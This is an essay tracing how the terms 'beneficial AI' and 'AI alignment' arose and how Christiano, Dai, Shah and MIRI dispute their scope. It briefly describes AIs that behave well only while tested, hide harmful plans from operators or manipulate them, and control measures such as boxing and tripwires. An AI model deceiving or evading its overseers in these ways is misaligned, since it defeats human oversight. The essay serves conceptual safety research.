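# "Beneficial AI" and "AI alignment" as names for the broad and the narrow problem

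## Where the two terms came from

"Beneficial AI" and "AI alignment" are two names for the effort to make advanced artificial intelligence turn out well. "Beneficial AI" means AI that has good consequences and, by extension, the whole field of work towards it, from machine learning to economics and law. Researchers use "AI alignment" in two senses. The narrow sense, intent alignment, means building an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, where the operator is the person or group whose wishes the AI should serve. The broad sense, outcome alignment, means designing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes, which makes the term nearly a synonym for "beneficial AI".

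People who argue over the broad and narrow senses often appeal to history, because they think whoever used a word first has some claim on it. Two of the most persistent are Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who prefers the narrow sense, and Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-time writer on AI risk who prefers the broad one. Most of the terms they inherited appeared within about a year, in 2014 and 2015, in writing by people who mostly knew each other.

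### Friendly AI and the control problem

The oldest related term is "Friendly AI", which Eliezer Yudkowsky brought into use in the early 2000s at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The 2009 third edition of the standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, cites Yudkowsky and discusses the challenges of building a friendly AI.

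Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, says that "Friendly AI" always meant the full technical problem of making powerful AI systems safe and aimable, but that "Friendliness" made it sound like a problem about values alone. Dai stresses that the term also covered the problem of finding out what people really value. Yudkowsky's proposal for that problem, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

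Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used a different name in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do" the control problem. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, briefly describes how he divides it into two parts. Both are versions of the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) whose interests may differ. The first arises between people, when a project's sponsor wants an employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes. The second arises between the developers and the AI they build. Developers cannot solve this second problem just by watching how the AI behaves, since an AI with other goals might behave well while it is being tested.

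Bostrom sorts the remedies into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control includes boxing (minimizing the AI's contact with the outside world), stunting (limiting its abilities or information), tripwires (hidden tests that shut it down if it exceeds a set limit) and incentives to cooperate.

The second principal-agent problem, or control problem, takes the developers' wishes as given, so a tyrant with a perfectly obedient AI would have solved it. This makes it much narrower than beneficial AI. Boxing also counts as a remedy, even though it may leave the AI's goals unchanged, so in this respect the control problem is wider than intent alignment, which concerns only what the AI is trying to do.

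### Alignment with human values

The uses of "aligned" that matter most to the later dispute begin in the last weeks of 2014. That November the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued in *The Myth Of AI*, on the website Edge, that fear of machines taking over rests on a mythology, almost a religion, attached to ordinary engineering. Russell was among those who replied. He thought the concern was not machine consciousness but the ability to make high-quality decisions. Quality here means the expected utility of an action, under a utility function that a human designer has presumably specified. Russell argued that this function may not match the values of the human race, which are hard to pin down. He added that a sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its task, because both help with the task.

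Russell added that when a system optimises over $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, with $k < n$, it will often set the other $n - k$ to extreme values if doing so improves the objective even slightly, because the objective does not constrain them. For example, a dispatch program whose objective includes delivery time but not pedestrian safety would put pedestrians in a great deal of danger for each second saved. Russell compared the result to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

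Russell proposed changing the goal of AI research from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, quoted the passage. In it, Russell also used the phrase that stuck, "the value alignment problem", which he expected people would have to solve even for relatively unintelligent systems if those systems worked among humans. Russell's problem is about whether an AI serves humanity, whereas Bostrom's second principal-agent problem is about whether it serves its developers. Russell's problem also begins well before superintelligence.

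On 23 December, about a month after Russell's reply, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a report by two of its researchers with the verb "align" in its title. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They reach this definition through three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers improve it, since the first version will contain mistakes.

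The word "reliably" is important here. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a genetic algorithm that was meant to make an oscillator but instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A search process that resourceful can pass every test and still do something else in use. Four of the report's six research topics concern reliability: realistic world models, decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. Work on these is meant to produce an architecture that is "alignable in the first place". The other two topics are tolerance of programmers' errors and the learning of values.

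This definition can be read as narrow or broad. It is about goals, which sounds narrow, but the goals have to be beneficial, and an operator's wishes may not be. Soares and Fallenstein also use "aligned" in more than one sense. Shortly after making reliability part of being aligned, they write that reliable, error-tolerant designs do good only if they are aligned with human interests. That sentence reads naturally only if "aligned" means having the right goals and reliability is a separate matter. A little later, they use "alignment" as the name of a subject, with issues that ordinary AI research would not get round to studying. Both later camps quoted this report.

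### Robust and beneficial AI

A much larger group signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on the direction of AI research, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which used the phrase "robust and beneficial" instead. The institute's page gives the date as 28 October 2015, although accounts of the letter usually place it in January of that year. The signatories observed that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". They wanted it to aim at benefiting society as well, both by achieving gains, possibly including an end to disease and poverty, and by avoiding pitfalls.

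They thought such research had to involve society as well as AI. The fields they listed were economics, law, philosophy, computer security, formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification) and the various branches of AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) used the same title for an article in *AI Magazine*, which gave examples of worthwhile research and said the list was not exhaustive. "Beneficial AI" is the broadest term in this history. A study of how AI will affect wages could count as work on beneficial AI even if it did not change how any machine was designed.

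But the signatories explained "robust and beneficial" in a way that suggests a narrower goal: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Taken alone, that goal is closer to Bostrom's second principal-agent problem than to a programme for economists and lawyers. It is also close to the narrow definition of alignment that Christiano published three years later, though his definition requires only that the AI try to do what we want.

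The letter has 11,251 signatures, according to its page. Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, all signed, so the two vocabularies did not belong to separate camps. Russell used both within about a year, "value alignment" for a technical problem and "robust and beneficial" for the field around it. Christiano has since called "beneficial AI" the older term. The letter is not enough to show that, because Russell's reply to Lanier and MIRI's report both came before it. Supporting his claim would require an earlier use of "beneficial AI".

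### Alignment as the name of a field

Yudkowsky then gave the name "alignment" to the whole field. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), published on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects, defined the topic as how to develop sufficiently advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He deliberately used "advanced agent" and "good" as placeholders for ideas that people were still debating. He also meant "AI alignment theory" to cover all research that bears on the problem, including work on the disputed question of how fast an AI might gain capability once it passes certain thresholds.

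He had reasons for rejecting the alternatives. "Control problem" can sound adversarial, as if the rocket were already pointing in a bad direction and the engineers had to wrestle with it. "Alignment" should suggest the ordinary business of aiming a rocket once you have built one. "AI safety" has the opposite fault, since it makes good behaviour sound like an extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up; staying up is part of what it is to build a bridge. (Russell had made nearly the same point about nuclear fusion, where containment is an intrinsic part of the research.)

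Most of this is about connotation, but the bridge argument also affects scope. Yudkowsky held that nobody can first build an advanced AI and then separately ensure that the outcomes are good. If he is right, alignment includes a large share of AI design, and its boundary becomes hard to define.

On the page, Yudkowsky also gives "Friendly AI" and "robust and beneficial AI" as other names for the research problem he calls "AI alignment". He credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem" for the main subproblem, which is matching an AI's preferences to human preferences, possibly idealised ones. Yudkowsky therefore already had separate names for the whole problem and its main part, with "beneficial AI" as a synonym for the whole.

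In practice the synonym was a poor fit, because the field was defined about as broadly as beneficial AI but its topics made it a branch of computer science and philosophy. An outline attached to the page lists these topics, nearly all of which concern the design of agents: corrigibility (an AI's readiness to accept correction), mild optimisation, interruptibility, penalties for side effects and logical uncertainty. The outline includes value alignment as one of seven design principles and omits economics and law, which the open letter's signatories had put near the front of their list.

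### Which sense came first

Until 2017, Christiano wrote about "AI control", following Bostrom, and his blog had that name. By his account, some people disliked "control", and in an email thread that year that included many people from MIRI, Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" as a name for Bostrom's second principal-agent problem. Christiano adopted the term, renamed his blog, and in April 2018 published his definition of an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. He has also said that he thinks he misunderstood what Bensinger meant.

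Dai argues that MIRI was already using "alignment" broadly, that it adopted the word as an exact replacement for "Friendliness", and that this earlier meaning should take priority. His main evidence is the Arbital definition. He also cites a related definition from the same site, under which an AI is "totally aligned" when it can assess the exact value of well-described outcomes, where "value" means whatever people really do or really should want. An AI could hardly meet that standard through good intentions alone, because it would also have to know a great deal about value.

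Dai's strongest evidence against Christiano is a 2017 document in which Christiano himself explained "AI alignment" as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". That phrase includes nothing about trying or about an operator. Dai also cites a post from the same year by Vladimir Slepnev, which supports both the narrow and the broad usage. Slepnev first describes alignment as ensuring that a future AI's goals match humanity's, which a reader promptly pointed out was the narrow usage, but then includes strategic research on social, economic and political issues.

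Christiano starts with Soares and Fallenstein, whose phrase "reliably pursues beneficial goals" he regards as basically his own definition, or perhaps a slightly weaker one, since doing what the user wants is just one beneficial goal among others. He then notes that whenever MIRI's people explained the word "alignment", they used the image of pointing an AI in a direction. One MIRI talk includes a slide whose message is the fear that it will be technically hard to point AIs in an intended direction. Christiano also argues that nearly every topic filed under alignment on Arbital fits the narrow definition, and that the researchers listed there were all working on the narrow problem.

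The argument from contents is good, and the outline on Yudkowsky's page mostly supports it. The exception, which Dai focused on, is the debate over the speed of capability gain. The argument from the image is weaker, because Yudkowsky used the rocket alongside the broad definition and evidently saw no conflict between them. An engineer can talk about pointing a rocket and mean everything it takes to reach the target.

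Bensinger's 2024 account makes the confusion look less like one person's doing. As he recalls, MIRI coordinated with Russell to introduce "AI alignment" because MIRI wanted a generic term with little content of its own that sounded more neutral than "Friendly AI". Russell, and later Christiano, wanted the term to mean something different, and MIRI failed to settle the meaning with Russell in time. Bensinger calls the result a namespace collision, a programmer's term for two things that end up with the same name. The dates fit his account, since Russell's phrase and MIRI's report appeared only weeks apart. But it is one participant's recollection of events ten years earlier, and he thinks the broad concept is too important to go without a name.

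Dai is right that the broad definition of "AI alignment" came first. It was on Arbital by 27 January 2017, more than a year before Christiano published his narrower one. Christiano at first thought the Arbital page was more recent, because it showed no date and the Internet Archive did not index it until late 2017, but he has since conceded that it came before his own usage. The history of the adjective "aligned" favours Christiano, because Russell and MIRI both applied it to a system's goals or utility function, although neither measured those goals against an operator's wishes, as he does. Neither the broad nor the narrow sense was therefore present at the beginning in the form its defenders now give it.

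Other points remain open. Yudkowsky began the Arbital page on 26 March 2015, but Dai could not find the original text and can document only the wording of the 2017 edit. The evidence for the conversations between MIRI and Russell, and for Bensinger's intentions in the email thread, is what the participants remember. Even a complete record would not show which usage serves readers better. In 2018, during the argument over precedence, Christiano asked Dai whether he objected to using "beneficial AI" as the broader term and "AI alignment" as the narrower one.

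## Which problems each definition includes

If an advanced AI could fit a definition of alignment and still go wrong in some way, the definition leaves that problem out, and people who want to work on the problem need another name for it. Christiano's question to Dai was about which problems "alignment" should include, so the details of Christiano's own definition matter.

### Christiano's definition

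In April 2018, Christiano wrote that an AI A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He defined the alignment problem as the problem of building powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators. He compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants.

Christiano lists several mistakes that an aligned assistant may still make. It may misunderstand an instruction. It may not know enough about the world to foresee a side effect, or enough about H to see that the side effect is bad. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. These mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned, because Christiano uses "aligned" to describe its motives, not its knowledge or ability. Knowing everything about H would make the assistant more useful without making it more aligned.

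Christiano treats moral mistakes in the same way. For example, an AI might commit "mindcrime" by harming conscious beings that it simulates in the course of its work. If it fails to notice that this is wrong, Christiano says it has made a moral error while trying to do what its operator wants, so it is still aligned. An AI that plots to kill everyone, and hides the plot because it knows its operator would object, is not aligned. But he accepts that an AI could technically kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what its operator wants, and he thinks any sensible definition will have this feature. Whether a failure is one of intent alignment therefore depends on why the AI did the harm, not on how much harm it did.

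That definition depends heavily on the word "trying", and Christiano admits that nobody knows quite how to apply it to an AI. He thinks it would be wrong to take the obvious approach and say that an AI is trying to achieve whatever objective its developers trained it on. His counterexample is that natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people do not generally try to have as many descendants as possible. The word also stops making sense for very weak systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has defended the definition, gives the example of a program that recognises handwritten digits, which is useful but is not trying to help anyone.

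Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, sees a deeper problem with the word "trying". Her example is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches what a person does, infers the goals that would explain it, and pursues those goals. If the AI's assumptions about human behaviour are poor, it may infer goals that are entirely wrong. You could then say that it is trying to do what the person wants but is mistaken about what that is, or that it is trying to do something unrelated. Kosoy concludes that intent alignment depends on how people interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself. Shah replies that her system is not intent aligned, although he can see the fuzziness, and that most cases would be fairly clear to someone with all the information about the situation.

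Kosoy's example is awkward for the definition because it is so ordinary. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 report had called inverse reinforcement learning a good start on getting an AI to learn its operator's preferences. Shah may be right that most cases are clear, but a definition based on motives needs some way to tell an AI that is trying to help but is mistaken from one that has the wrong goal, and the two may behave the same way for a long time.

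Christiano thinks the other half of his definition, "what H wants", is even more problematic than "trying". Dai at first took the phrase in its everyday sense, in which an AI that does as H asks is aligned even if H is wrong about their own values and asks for something harmful. Christiano replied that he meant an idealised kind of wanting, which he found hard to define, and that for him adding "truly" only gave emphasis. He thought ordinary English already worked a little like this. If someone trying to help you get what you want does not mention a fact that would completely change your mind, you would normally say they had made a mistake.

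Dai did not think readers would pick this up. He said that in everyday use, both "want" and "values" mean something like a person's current understanding of what they want. Suppose H orders an AI to do something that H would reject after a week's thought. An aligned AI can carry out the order on the everyday reading. On Christiano's reading, it should be trying to serve the view that H would reach, though it might guess that view wrongly.

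Christiano counts clarifying the meaning of "what H wants" as part of the alignment problem, but not finding out what people want. The first can be done without the second, just as you can set out an executor's duties without knowing what is in any particular will. An AI designer would have to say what it means to defer to H's wishes, but could leave the AI to discover them.

### Apples and oranges

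Christiano makes his definition more precise with a distinction that philosophers draw between two readings of a sentence. Suppose A goes to the shop to buy apples because A thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on which reading we use.

On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the answer is no. The thing H wants is oranges, and A is not trying to get oranges. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the answer is yes, because A's aim is to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be, and buying apples is only A's best guess. In logical notation, the two readings differ in whether H's wants come outside or inside the scope of the trying:

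$$\text{de re:}\quad \exists x\,[\mathrm{Want}_H(x) \wedge \mathrm{Try}_A(x)]$$

$$\text{de dicto:}\quad \mathrm{Try}_A\big(\exists x\,[\mathrm{Want}_H(x) \wedge \mathrm{Do}_A(x)]\big)$$

The first formula means that H wants something and A is trying to do that thing. The second means that A's goal is to do something H wants, whatever that may be.

Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so the assistant with the apples is aligned. In the opposite case, an AI has a fixed goal of buying oranges and happens to work for H, who likes oranges. This AI passes the *de re* test but fails Christiano's. Nothing goes wrong until H wants pears and the AI buys more oranges. The assistant with the apples, however, has a reason to change what it buys once it learns of its mistake.

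Christiano says that an aligned AI would also try to do what H wants when clarifying H's preferences. It should decide whether to ask which fruit H prefers by considering how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong too, for example by not realising that H would have been happy to be interrupted.

Shah later pointed out that researchers had already formalised something similar in a simple setting. In an assistance game, an AI and a human share a goal that only the human knows. The AI keeps a probability distribution over possible goals and gathers information about the human's preferences so that it can help more effectively. Shah sees intent alignment as a kind of generalisation of these games. The mathematics of assistance games relies on strong assumptions, such as that the human has a fixed goal and knows it.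 He hopes that an AI with the right motives would show the same good behaviour without those assumptions.

The two readings also explain much of the disagreement over MIRI's phrase "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which Christiano regards as nearly his own definition. Dai thinks the word "reliably" suggests the *de re* reading, since most people would say an AI that correctly brings oranges pursues a beneficial goal more reliably than one that brings apples. Christiano answered that nobody could want a definition that ruled out every harmful subgoal, because an AI would need perfect knowledge of the world to meet it.

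Dai reasonably gets around this by treating "reliable" and "beneficial" as matters of degree. An AI that does what H wants is then moderately aligned in MIRI's sense, and one that succeeds in working out and satisfying H's true values is much more aligned. An AI doesn't have to be perfect to count as aligned to some degree. Learning H's true values makes it more aligned in MIRI's sense but makes no difference on Christiano's definition.

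### Motivation and competence

Shah interprets Christiano's definition as covering one of two parts of the overall task, which is to build AI systems that do what people want. The first part, which he calls motivation, is building an AI that is trying to do what people want, and this is intent alignment. The second, which he calls competence, is making that AI capable enough to succeed.

Researchers had for some time divided the problem differently. They first defined the behaviour they wanted, usually as a utility function that ranks every outcome, and then looked for a way to optimise for it. Shah calls this the definition-optimisation decomposition. In the fruit shopper example, a designer using this approach would have to write down how much H likes oranges and apples, along with everything else H cares about, and then build a machine that gets the highest score.

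Shah prefers the new split partly because a small error in the definition can do serious harm. A powerful optimiser will exploit any gap between the written goal and the real one, a tendency usually called Goodhart's law. He expects a well-motivated but somewhat incompetent AI to cause smaller problems, since it would want people to correct it. He also notes that people can clearly have the right motives. It is easy to imagine a person honestly trying to help you, but much harder to imagine one who could write out the best behaviour for your goals, or carry it out. The new split also allows for conversation between an AI and a person, which fits awkwardly into a scheme where the designer defines everything at the start.

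Shah admits that his split is informal, whereas the older one can use the mathematics of expected utility. He also expects many researchers to say that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave as if it maximises some utility function, so its designers will have to face the old problems under either split. He does not find that argument convincing.

The two splits classify some problems very differently. In the older split, working out what people really value is the whole of the first half, and nothing else can safely start without it. In Shah's split, it is a task for the AI to be good at, so it belongs with competence and falls outside intent alignment. Dai accepts Shah's split as a way to break up a large problem, but he dislikes this consequence because he thinks working out what people value is crucial.

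He also doubts that motivation and competence can be separated. If someone found the right utility function, they could give it to any safe optimiser, including a more powerful one built years later. Motivation does not seem to transfer in this way. Suppose researchers solved motivation by building a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H. They would then have a system about as competent as that person, with no obvious way to give its good motives to a more capable system. Shah agreed that this is a drawback, and that nobody can formally specify a "motivation" in a way that would let researchers solve competence separately. He hoped to solve motivation first and leave competence for later. Christiano's complaint about the older split is that the AIs people will probably build do not fit it either, because they will not have a separate goal and optimiser.

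### Nine problems under four definitions

The table shows which of nine problems each of four definitions includes. The definitions are Christiano's, MIRI's from 2014, Yudkowsky's on Arbital (developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes), and "AI that has good consequences", which is how Christiano explains "beneficial AI". The first two define what it is for a system to be aligned, so a problem is "in" if a system that still had it would not count as aligned. The last two cover a field of work, so a problem is "in" if solving it would help AI turn out well.

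"Stated" means someone in the debate has given the answer in writing and the others have not objected. "Inferred" means the answer seems to follow from the wording. "Disputed" means people have read the same words differently.

| Problem | Christiano | MIRI, 2014 | Arbital | AI that has good consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factual mistake about the operator's wishes | Out (stated) | Disputed | In (inferred) | In (inferred) |
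| Containing a hostile AI | Out (stated) | Out (inferred) | In (inferred) | In (inferred) |
| Working out what is morally right | Out (stated) | Disputed | In (stated) | In (stated) |
| Misuse by an authorised operator | Out (inferred) | In (inferred) | In (inferred) | In (inferred) |
| Value corruption | Mostly out (stated) | Partly in (stated) | In (stated) | In (inferred) |
| Sharing the gains from AI | Out (inferred) | In (inferred) | In (inferred) | In (inferred) |
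| Forecasting how fast AI improves | Out (inferred) | Out (inferred) | In (stated) | In (inferred) |
| Ordinary capability research | Out (stated) | Out (stated) | Disputed | In (inferred) |
| Assurance | Out (inferred) | Out, but part of the research programme (stated) | In (inferred) | In (inferred) |

The entries for factual mistakes follow from the example of the apples and oranges. Arbital's entries are easier to settle than MIRI's, because an AI that was wrong about the fruit would not meet the standard for a "totally aligned" AI in Yudkowsky's *Total alignment*.

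Containment seems to be the clearest exclusion under Christiano's definition, and he gives a secure box as an example of what he leaves out. But after people discussed the definition in April 2018, he and others more or less settled on a wider one, which was to make the AI try to do the right thing or cope with the problems that arise when it tries to do the wrong thing. The second option includes containment. Christiano later said he should have updated his definition to match, though he thought both versions covered much the same research.

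Soares and Fallenstein were doubtful about containment, because a superintelligent system might use its hardware in ways nobody had foreseen. They wanted to design agents with no incentive to escape, but still named reliable containment as research that could prove fruitful. The later *What is it to solve the alignment problem* goes further and defines success without assuming that the AI systems are themselves "aligned", a definition it calls "somewhat deviant". If people could safely get the main benefits of superintelligence from a system that did not share their values, that might count as solving the alignment problem even though no AI was aligned in Christiano's sense.

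The dispute over moral questions is partly about what MIRI meant. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an AI could answer questions that its operators cannot, as when people want it to do what they would want if they were better people. They include the question of how to act under moral uncertainty, but they call it philosophical, while they call nearly all their other open questions technical. Dai thinks that MIRI's published definitions include moral philosophy. Christiano doubted that MIRI meant this, because a remark by Bensinger seemed to treat ordinary moral philosophy as a separate subject. Dai had not seen the remark and admitted that it made MIRI's meaning less clear. He and Christiano did agree about Arbital's wording, which Christiano said, as a criticism, "absolutely includes" moral philosophy.

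Misuse and the sharing of gains both depend on whose interests count. Christiano's definition allows the operator to be a tyrant, as does Bostrom's control problem. Christiano's idealised reading of "wants" helps only if the tyrant would give up tyranny on reflection, and some would not. MIRI's definition is stricter because helping a tyrant is not a beneficial goal. Soares and Fallenstein warn that total control over a superintelligent system would give a few people unprecedented power, and suggest that designers consider the interests of all humanity, or perhaps of all sentient life. They raise these questions but largely leave them aside.

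Soares and Fallenstein (2014) added a footnote to their definition in a revised version of *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They say that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be a more careful wording, because they would not want to benefit humans at the expense of sentient animals or machines. A system could meet the original definition but not this one, for example by making every human rich through factory farming. Christiano's definition mentions only the operator, so the footnote would make no difference to it.

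Christiano's definition covers only some forms of value corruption, meaning harmful change in people's values caused by AI. It applies when an AI manipulates its own operator against the operator's wishes, because the AI's motives are at fault. Soares and Fallenstein also include this case, since they want agents with no incentive to manipulate or deceive the people in charge of them. Dai worries just as much about AIs that mean well. They might give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or invent pleasures much harder to resist than social media. They might also respond to a sincere request for a moral argument with one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Under Shah's split, these harms from well-meaning AIs are failures of competence.

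People may also need to defend their values against someone else's AIs. Dai complained that Shah's split moved this problem out of alignment. Christiano replied that no settled definition had included it, since it wasn't part of any that Bensinger proposed in their email discussion. That is fair as a description of the emails, but Dai was relying on what MIRI and Arbital had published.

Christiano's definition clearly excludes ordinary capability research, since he says that improving an assistant's knowledge or ability does not make it more aligned. Soares and Fallenstein also cover only tools for designing aligned systems, although their original report concedes that progress on their topics could make it easier to design intelligent systems in general. It is less clear whether Arbital's definition includes capability research. Christiano asked Dai whether it included making an AI better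 at predicting the world, since better predictions lead to better outcomes. Dai thought it did, at least for predictions that could lead to an existential catastrophe if the AI made them badly. Christiano considered a definition unacceptable if it could not separate alignment from capability.

Yudkowsky explicitly included forecasting in Arbital's definition. Christiano's and MIRI's definitions exclude it because forecasts don't change what any particular AI is trying to do.

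Assurance means establishing, with good evidence, that a system is as safe or aligned as its developers claim. An AI could be trying to help its operator even if nobody could know it, so strictly speaking Christiano's definition does not include assurance. I would not put much weight on this entry, because his "alignment problem" is the problem of building such systems, and developers who could not tell whether they had succeeded would not have much of a solution. Soares and Fallenstein distinguish a system's being aligned from justified confidence that it is, and they think such confidence requires theory as well as testing. They compare this to chess, where it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical shortcut before understanding the game as a tree of possible moves.

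### The imitation and the oracle

Dai raised the case in the exchange that is hardest to classify as a failure of motivation or of competence. Suppose researchers have built a perfect imitation of a person who really wants to help H. To make it more capable, they connect it to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation is not very careful and asks an unsafe question. While answering, the oracle begins to optimise for something harmful, and the world is destroyed.

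Shah first answered that this was clearly a failure of competence, because the imitation did not want to destroy the world and presumably did not foresee that its question would do so. Dai replied that it also looked like a failure of motivation, because once the oracle started its harmful optimisation, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wanted. He then asked whether safety researchers would be solving part of intent alignment for this system if they worked out in advance which questions were safe to ask. He thought it would be very strange to say no.

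Shah realised he had been judging the imitation alone. He said the imitation was intent aligned and that a list of safe questions would make it more competent. He did not want to apply the split to the imitation and the oracle together, because they were several agents with no single motivation. If pressed, he would say the combination failed on motivation.

Christiano's own plan for building aligned AI was to train a system to approximate HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Dai pointed out that HCH is also a system of several agents, so Shah's reply seemed to make the split useless for the plan it was meant to support.

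Christiano did not accept that the number of agents mattered. He thought "trying" applied as well to a group as to an individual, and that even a very simple theoretical agent might not be trying to do just one thing. He concluded that the oracle is not aligned when it receives questions that trigger harmful optimisation, and that the imitation and oracle together are not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. For systems whose parts have different aims, he suggested a stricter wording, that A is aligned with H if everything A is trying to do is what H wants, though he did not think this was great either.

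Shah then approximately agreed with Christiano. He withdrew his general claim about systems of several agents and said instead that this particular system was incoherent. You could say that it was not intent aligned without being able to say what one thing it was trying to do. He thought it plausible that HCH was coherent. Dai answered that HCH could go wrong in much the same way if the person at the top asked for an approximation of the user's utility function and then for the action that would maximise it.

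By the end, all three were willing to call the combined system unaligned, at least once the dangerous question came up. They found it harder to separate motivation from competence. The imitation errs out of ignorance, much like Christiano's well-meaning assistant who builds an unaligned AI by accident. But its mistake starts another powerful optimiser running, and if you count that optimiser as part of the system, the same event becomes a failure of motivation. Similarly, research on safe questions is work on competence if the system is the imitation alone, and work on intent alignment if the system includes both.

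Christiano's verdict also makes alignment depend on both the system and the situation. Dai asked him when anyone could then say they had solved the problem for a given AI. He suggested it might be when people can reasonably expect to keep the AI, for some reasonable length of time, out of situations where its alignment fails. To meet that standard, they would have to know which situations those are, and good motives alone would not give them that knowledge.

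## The 2018 proposal and the reasons given for it

Dai and Christiano argued about names in the comments under Christiano's definition. Dai wanted a word for the whole effort to make AI turn out well, including problems whose importance people still disputed. He thought the problem Christiano considered most urgent could have its own word too. He asked whether Christiano objected to using "AI alignment" for the whole effort, as Arbital did, and "AI motivation" for the narrower problem. The name "AI motivation" came from Shah's split between motivation and competence.

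Christiano objected that most people who wrote about "alignment" were writing about the narrow problem, so the narrow problem should keep the word. He also said the word suited that problem but not the whole field, which already had the name "beneficial AI". He thought "AI motivation" was a poor name for a kind of engineering. He added that people changed their terms too often. He had changed the terms on his own blog several times because others asked him to, and he thought every change made things more confusing.

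Christiano then offered two other arrangements. The first let Dai use "alignment" for the broad problem and used "value alignment" for the narrow one. People had usually read "value alignment" *de re*, meaning that an AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is not aligned, so Christiano said he would add "*de dicto*" whenever he needed to be more precise. The second reversed Dai's proposal by using "beneficial AI" as the broader term and "AI alignment" as the narrower one, and Christiano asked whether Dai objected to it.

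Dai would accept "value alignment" if Christiano would err on the side of adding the qualifier. He preferred "beneficial AI", which he wrote seemed "best to me on the merits of the terms alone", leaving aside earlier usage. He would be fine with that term if everyone could coordinate to switch to it, and he did not defend "AI motivation".

Christiano guessed that MIRI would find "beneficial AI" too broad. This puzzled Dai, because someone from MIRI, probably Yudkowsky, had written the Arbital definition of "alignment", which was itself very broad. Christiano said he didn't really know what anyone at MIRI thought. He had based his guess on three things: Bensinger disliked several other names that seemed too broad, MIRI tended to use "alignment" for a much narrower class of problems than people usually discuss under "beneficial AI", and Yudkowsky seemed frustrated with people who raised other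 problems under that heading.

He thought all of this evidence was weak. Bensinger had been speaking off the cuff, not for MIRI, and might have been reacting to the cultural baggage of the other names. MIRI's habits did not indicate much. Yudkowsky might have been annoyed by people's interest in nearer-term AI, or by what he saw as their factual errors. But Christiano ended by saying he would "consider it great" if people standardised on "beneficial AI" for AI that has good consequences and "AI alignment" for the narrower problem of aligning an AI's motivation, preferences or goals.

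Christiano and Dai had now endorsed the same pair of names, though Dai's endorsement depended on other people. Christiano would have to change very little, since he already used "alignment" in the narrow sense. People who used it for the broad problem, as Yudkowsky and Dai did, would have to change their usage.

### Splitting a word

Christiano's rule is that when a term is split in two, the meaning intended in the vast majority of existing uses should keep the old word. Suppose that 90 of every 100 past uses of "alignment" meant the narrow problem. If the narrow sense keeps the word, readers have to reinterpret the other ten uses, whereas if the broad sense keeps it, writers need a new word for what they meant in the 90.

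The rule works best when the two senses exclude each other, but here the narrow problem is part of the broad one. Someone who works on an AI's motives therefore also works on "alignment" in the broad sense, and saying that they work on alignment is true in either sense. Christiano partly concedes this when he says that "motivation" would be more specific than "alignment" and "usually just as accurate". He also relied on this point when he offered to use "value alignment". He said that everything he worked on was also relevant on the *de re* reading, so a reader who took the phrase that way would be right, only less precise. However, if "alignment" is reserved for the narrow problem, some old sentences become false, such as Yudkowsky's statement that alignment theory includes forecasting how fast AI will gain capability.

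This holds only for sentences about what people work on. There it might favour Dai, since a loss of precision is better than an error. But if a writer says "this method would solve alignment" and means the narrow problem, a reader who takes the word broadly will think the writer is claiming far more than he intended. Dai worried about this kind of misreading when he asked Christiano for more qualifiers.

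Nobody in the exchange produced a count, and Christiano's claim about the vast majority rests on his familiarity with the writing. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, a later essay, partly supports him. It uses "aimability" for the technical problem of getting an AI to do what people intend, whether or not their intentions are good, and claims that almost all technical work on alignment is work on aimability.

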